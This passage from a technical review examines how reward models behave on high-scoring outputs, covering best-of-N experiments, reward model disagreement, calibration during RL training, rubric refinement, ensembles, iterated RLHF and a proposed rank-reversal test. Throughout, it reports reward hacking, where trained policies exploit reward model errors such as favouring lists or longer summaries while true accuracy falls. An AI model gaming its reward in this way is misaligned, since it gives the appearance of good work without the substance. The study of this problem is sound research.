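
Yano and colleagues tested reward models much further into the high-score tail. They used an existing dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They scored the responses with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2 and simulated best-of-N selection up to N = 8,192. The KL divergence at that N is about 8.0 nats, compared with 2.5 at N = 32.

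They publish accuracy at nine values of N for four of the six reward models. The table shows four of those values.

| N | Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B | Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 33.1% | 32.6% | 31.5% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 33.0% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 37.5% | 37.3% | 34.3% |

In this experiment, the order of the reward models is the same at all nine values, and accuracy rises throughout for every model. The gap between the best and the worst grows from 2.0 to 5.1 points as selection gets stronger.

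Three of the four reward models come from one family and differ mainly in size, so the stable order partly repeats what Gao and colleagues found for reward models of different sizes. The table starts at N = 32, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on ordinary pairs would have given the same order. It also omits RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, for which declines were especially common and which was therefore the most likely to have fallen in the ranking.

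The rising averages are surprising because the conditions for an eventual decline were common. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread. In those cases, the formula for N* from the earlier section predicts that wrong answers will get the top score at large enough N. For the Ai2 reward model on GSM8K, the published means and variances give an N* of only about 18.

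One reason for the mismatch is that the extra spread is often in the low scores. In Yano and colleagues' results, the scores of wrong answers stretch further down than up in 12 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, including all six on GSM8K. Very low scores widen the spread but never win a best-of-N selection. Because the formula assumes Gaussian scores, which are symmetrical, the wider spread raises the predicted risk of selecting a wrong answer. For one reward model, a Gaussian distribution passed a standard test of fit on only 9% of the sets of wrong answers they examined.

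Accuracy did fall on some problems. On those that the team classes as reward hacking, the smallest Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.8% at N = 32 to 3.7% at N = 8,192. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the group contains only problems where selection went wrong. At N = 8,192, the simulation also draws most of the pool, so the result for each problem depends on a handful of top-scored responses. Even a good reward model will rank a wrong answer first on some problems.

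The team proposes a method that caps the number of samples for each problem without using labels. After at least 32 responses, the method estimates N* from the scores and stops sampling once N has passed that estimate. It is more useful for saving computation than for improving answers. With a maximum of 8,192 responses, it saved between 21% and 32% of the samples, while overall accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for the Ai2 model.

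### Reward models that match on ordinary data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether reward models with the same ordinary accuracy would still agree after optimisation. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

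The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pairs. At the largest model size, their mean accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The team then used one reward model to select the best of N summaries and scored that summary with the others.

| N | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Share of the gain that different pretraining confirms |
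|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 76% |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 76% |

About three quarters of the gain also appears in the scores of reward models with different pretraining, whether the summary was chosen from two candidates or 64 (last column, calculated from the team's figures). Across both tasks with published figures and all three sizes, this share fell by at most 3.4 points between N = 2 and the largest N. The gap between the first and third columns of scores still grows with N, which the team describes as growing disagreement. But ordinary noise would also produce a roughly constant share, so these results give little sign that the reward models became less reliable on higher-scored outputs.

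The reward models often chose different summaries as the best. At N = 64, two of the largest models with different pretraining picked the same summary 26% of the time. Such disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, since several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. The team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy at intervals during training and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell over time, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. Range restriction may explain part of the fall, if the trained policy writes summaries of more similar quality.

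This experiment also shows how reward models of different accuracy fared. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, judged the trained policies.

| KL penalty β | Largest (71.4% accuracy) | Middle (69.3%) | Smallest (65.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.51 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |

Training overoptimised badly against the smallest reward models once β fell below 0.1, and slightly against the middle size at the end. But the order of the three sizes never changed, and the gaps between them became much wider. The same order held on the dialogue task.

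The judge had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may share their mistakes. Judging with PaLM 2, which had not learned from those preferences, revealed more overoptimisation. Some errors were common to all the reward models, which limits the usefulness of *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models. On the dialogue task, about 8% of the human-rated answers were in list form, but the share rose to about half after training against three of the five reward models shown. Training against an ensemble doubled the length of summaries.

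### True correctness logged during training

Researchers who train policies usually don't check the reward model's scores on the policy's new responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked them in mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with the known solution. In each run, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps and recorded whether each of the 25,600 responses was correct. The training method samples eight answers to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

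The reward came from a *decision model*, a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an added component that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The team adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then kept the adjustment fixed. For comparison, they built a second judge from the same underlying language model, using its ordinary next-word probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" with the same kind of adjustment.

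Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct, after grouping answers by predicted probability.

| | Decision model | Next-word judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on the 1,024 adjustment answers | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| Calibration error on the policy's own answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| AUC for correct against wrong answers from the policy | 0.956 | 0.943 |
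| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59% | 52% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH-500 after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy started at 72.2% on MATH-500. Training on the known solutions raised it to 76.9%, while random rewards raised it only to 72.8%. The decision model trained the policy about as well as the known solutions did.

The decision model's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. If the policy had learned to exploit the decision model's mistakes, the score would have risen relative to the true accuracy. The next-word judge also underestimated the true accuracy, by 9 to 13 points.

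The two judges had similar calibration errors on the adjustment answers, but on the policy's answers one error was about twice the other. As with the T5 reward models, a small difference on ordinary data grew during training, but it didn't reverse. The decision model also separated correct from wrong answers better on ordinary responses, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.71 over five tasks, and it kept its lead on the policy's answers. The two trained policies differed by 1.3 points, which is too little to establish which judge trained the better one.

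This is good evidence that a reward can remain accurate while a policy changes, but the test was fairly easy. The policy trained for only 100 steps, and the judge was about 15 times its size. The calibration error averages over all the policy's answers, so a few wrong answers with very high scores would hardly affect it. The researchers ran each training condition only once, and their company built the decision model.

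The decision model did worse when the team trained only on 1,758 hard problems, most of which the policy usually got wrong. On average, it estimated that 28% of the answers were correct, but only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

A change in the mix of problems is a simpler explanation than overoptimisation. Overoptimisation probably wasn't the cause, because the share of wrong answers that the decision model accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. In the adjustment data, 36% of the answers were correct. By Bayes' rule, evidence that supports a 70% probability there supports only 46% when 17% of answers are correct. Accounting for this lowers every estimate but keeps answers with different estimates in the same order, so the error would hardly matter for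 best-of-N. Agnihotri and Kapoor expect that about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems would correct it.

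## Training and testing reward models for high-quality outputs

The experiments above tested finished reward models. Developers can also try to build reward models that stay accurate on excellent responses, or to limit the harm from those that don't.

### Refining rubrics on the best responses

Zhang and colleagues argued that ordering the best responses correctly is enough for effective training, and they built a method around that idea. It uses a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

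reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Excellent responses often meet the same criteria and so tie. The method adds criteria that separate them:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, uses the rubric to score a pool of responses from strong language models.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring responses and rewrites the rubric to tell them apart.
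4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric.

One example prompt is a request for the likely diagnosis of a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro name cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another about which other nerves the clot may affect. Only the first response meets them, so the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

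A new criterion can always break a tie, but it improves the reward only if the response it favours is better, which depends on GPT-4.1's judgement.

### Results of training on the rubrics

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" condition used a pool of responses from 16 leading models.

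| Training | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% |
| Imitating great responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
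| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the cleanest, because both rubrics were refined once. The great pair gave a higher win rate in every domain. Its average lead was 2.6 points on the three test sets with 1,000 prompts each (the table omits a second set of general prompts). The standard error was about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

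The experiment has no condition with four good pairs, so extra refinement could explain the further gain from one great pair to four. The evidence that diversity helps is even weaker. Diversity added between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the largest gain is only about 1.4 standard errors.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that GPT-4.1's preferences would serve as the true reward, as a gold model's would. The design probably inflates the win rates of all the rubric-trained policies, because training on GPT-4.1's criteria should produce responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. But it can't easily explain why great pairs beat good ones, since GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics for both. It could explain some of the gain from further rounds, since each round is another chance for GPT-4.1's preferences to enter the rubric. Scores also rose on HealthBench,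 a medical benchmark with expert-curated criteria, so using GPT-4.1 in both roles is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses directly worked almost as well as using one great pair on general and health prompts, but much worse on finance prompts. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the first rubric or the single-pair rubrics peaked early and then got worse. With four great and diverse pairs, policies declined much later.

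### Accuracy on high-reward pairs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each rubric's rankings matched GPT-4.1's on pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. High-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from the weaker base model.

| Rubric | High-reward pairs | Low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
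| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

In these figures, refining on a good pair gave higher accuracy on low-reward pairs, while refining on a great pair gave higher accuracy on high-reward pairs and a better policy. But if each prompt supplied one pair and the rubrics' mistakes were independent, the two accuracy gaps are only 0.6 and 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain this rank reversal.

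The four-pair rubrics also swap ranks, but here the diverse version trained the better policy in every domain despite being slightly less accurate on high-reward pairs.

All the high-reward accuracies are below 50% because ties count as errors. If the first rubric orders untied pairs at least as well as chance, it must leave at least 19% of the high-reward pairs tied. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to at least 50%, above every refined rubric. The rise from 40.3% to 49.2% could therefore come entirely from having fewer ties. Counting each tie as half right would help to separate this effect from better ordering. The better policies suggest that the new criteria carry information, since a policy could learn nothing from ties broken at random.

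Excellent responses don't help every kind of reward model. The team trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between health responses, then trained a policy against each one.

| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The base policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

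Training the reward model only on pairs of great responses made the result worse. Adding these pairs to the policy's own responses raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model had learned surface features that a language-model judge scores highly. They note that other teams have succeeded with outside responses using up to 20 million examples, compared with 5,000 here. The ordinary reward model trained on the policy's own responses also had a higher win rate than the first rubric, so any advantage of rubrics here came from refining them.

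### What ensembles can repair

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps when each makes its own mistakes, because a response that one model overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much of the error remains. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

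σ² × (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

As J grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². The ensemble is therefore equivalent to J/(1 + (J−1)ρ) independent reward models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. Four such judges reduce the typical error by 18%, whereas four independent ones would halve it. The true equivalent may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise looks like an error that all four judges share.

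The formula also shows why a leaderboard is a poor guide to building an ensemble. If model A's errors have variance 1, averaging A with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with A's lowers the variance only to 0.9. Averaging A with a less accurate model, whose errors have variance 1.5 but are uncorrelated with A's, lowers it to 0.63.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more hopeful result about averaging reward models. It considers the policy that exactly solves KL-penalised training against the average of n reward models. As n grows, this policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised for true reward. The upper bound on the expected gap shrinks like 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves the bound.

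Monteiro Paes and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose errors average to zero for every response, which excludes a shared preference for length. If all the models overrate long answers, adding more of them brings the average closer to the wrong reward. They leave such systematic bias to future work. The limit also depends on the KL penalty, and they show that errors do more damage as the penalty weakens, so a developer can't use 1/√n alone to work out how many models strong optimisation requires.

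If reward models all overrate long answers, a developer can't detect the error by looking for disagreement between them, because their scores would be the same if long answers really were better. Detecting it requires outside labels or some further assumption.

Afrin and Shihab compared five judges, singly and in every combination, in a best-of-32 experiment on school mathematics. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

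Ensembles also help somewhat during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. Late in training, however, the ensemble's reward kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

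### Retraining on fresh labels

Reward models learn mostly from the starting policy's responses, few of which are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason reward models become unreliable at high rewards. Some teams therefore collect new human labels on the improved policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat, which is slow and expensive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better of each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy.

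Training on fresh responses helped even without a larger training set. The fourth reward model, trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs, had no more data than the first. The first policy's gold score fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while the fourth policy's stayed positive beyond that point. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

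Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, training couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. The experiment used small models, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models. It also started with fewer comparisons than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Pooling labels may therefore have helped more than it would for a well-trained reward model.

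The larger reward models consistently gave better policies than the smaller ones across the rounds, so retraining did not change their order. Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would also preserve the order of reward models of similar size but different origins.

### Selection that adapts to the highest scores

*Best-of-Tails* keeps the reward model and changes how strongly selection favours its highest scores. The method first rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. For each prompt, it then takes the K highest scores, with K about √N, and computes the Hill estimate

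κ = average over the top K of log( (1 − score ranked K+1) / (1 − this score) )

κ is large when the top K scores are much closer to the maximum possible score than the next-highest score is. With K = 2 and a third-best score of 0.80, top scores of 0.99 and 0.98 give κ = 2.65, while 0.82 and 0.81 give κ = 0.08.

The method converts κ to a number α between 1 and 2, and selects one of the N responses at random with a probability proportional to its weight:

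α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

weight = (1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here λ sets the strength of selection and κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches exp(score/λ), which strongly favours high scores. At α = 2, the weight grows linearly with the score. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 1.7 times as likely when α = 2.

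The experiments covered three policies and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. Best-of-N often improved at first and then got worse, while the straight-line rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails combined some of the strengths of both, but its advantage varied. It beat both with Mistral-7B and a Gemma reward model on MATH, but only matched best-of-N with Llama models on MMLU and the straight-line rule with Gemma models on GSM8K.

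Because κ₀ is the median, about half the prompts get an α above 1.5 however good the reward model is. The method can therefore rank prompts by apparent risk but can't detect when a reward model is reliable on all of them. It also estimates risk from scores alone, and very high scores may just mean that the answers are very good. In Gui and colleagues' experiment, the spread of the highest scores did not predict where best-of-N would do harm.

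The Hill estimate is also noisy. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, which is 38% of κ at N = 50 and 18% at N = 1,024. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare Best-of-Tails with their own label-based budget caps because their public data lacked the information needed to rescale the scores.

### A test for rank reversal

A developer choosing between several reward models could test whether the ones that do better on ordinary responses also do better on the highest-reward responses, keeping the prompts and starting policy the same.

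1. Sample 100 responses to each of 1,750 prompts and score them all with every reward model. This step needs no labels.
2. Label two random responses to each prompt, and use the pairs to rank the reward models by ordinary accuracy.
3. Label the response that each reward model scores highest for each prompt, and rank the reward models by the mean true reward of these responses.
4. Collect excellent responses from stronger language models, ask people to compare them in pairs, and rank the reward models by accuracy on these pairs.
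5. Train policies against each reward model with the same recipe, label their responses after fixed amounts of training, and rank the reward models by the results.

The number of prompts depends on how often the reward models' choices differ in quality. Let δ be the true difference between two reward models in the share of top responses that are correct. Let d be the share of prompts for which exactly one of the two top responses is correct. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the test needs about

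7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ² prompts

With δ = 3 points and d = 20%, the developer would need about 1,730 prompts. If the developer tested each reward model on a different set of prompts and about 60% of the top responses were correct, each model would need about 4,200. Testing both models on the same prompts requires fewer because it removes the variation in difficulty between prompts.

The table gives the labels for five reward models.

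| Part of the test | What people or programs label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | Two random responses to each of 1,750 prompts | 3,500 |
| Score tails | Five top responses to each of 1,750 prompts | up to 8,750 |
| Quality tail | Pairs of excellent responses | 1,700 |
| Trained policies | Responses to 600 prompts from three runs per reward model | 9,000 |
| Total | | about 23,000 |

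The random responses supply at most about 875 pairs with one right and one wrong answer. These are enough to detect a gap of about 4 points between two reward models if the models disagree on a fifth of the pairs. The 1,700 excellent pairs are enough to detect a 4-point gap if the models disagree on 35% of them. The score tails will need fewer than the maximum number of labels because reward models sometimes choose the same response.

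If answers are only right or wrong, a program can often label them at almost no cost, and the quality-tail step is unnecessary because all correct answers are equally good. Open-ended responses need human judges. Replacing them with a single learned judge is risky, since Afrin and Shihab found a rank correlation of −0.21 between two such judges' scores on open-ended prompts.

The developer can also use the trained policies to test whether each reward model ranks new kinds of response correctly, and should pool the responses from all the policies to do so. Testing reward model A only on responses from a policy optimised against A would understate A's accuracy, for the same reason that a hiring test looks less accurate among the people it selected. Best-of-N samples can't replace the policies' responses, even at the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came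 close to the highest average score possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell far short.

To calculate intervals, the developer resamples prompts, keeping each prompt's responses together, and recomputes both differences between A and B each time. The developer can conclude that the ranking reverses if the interval for A's lead on ordinary pairs is entirely above zero and the interval for its lead at the top is entirely below zero. Comparing five reward models involves ten pairs, so some apparent reversals will be due to chance. A strict correction for ten comparisons requires about 70% more prompts.

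Guaranteeing a limit on the worst error that selection could cause would require far more data than a comparison. Afrin and Shihab derived such a guarantee, but with 80 labelled pairs it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

Existing studies have carried out different parts of the test. Gui and colleagues labelled top-scored responses for 13 reward models and calculated intervals, but did not use trained policies. Yano and colleagues compared reward models much further into the score tail, but started at N = 32 instead of with ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary and excellent pairs and also trained policies, but only for versions of one rubric method. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, but did not check how accurately the reward models ordered the new responses. Agnihotri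 and Kapoor checked this for two judges.

Apart from the excellent pairs, the first three steps of the test need no new labels for the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues studied, because the public pools from Preference Proxy Evaluations already contain 32 labelled responses to each of 2,555 prompts. If d is 20%, these are enough to detect differences of about 2.5 points between two reward models at any N up to 32.
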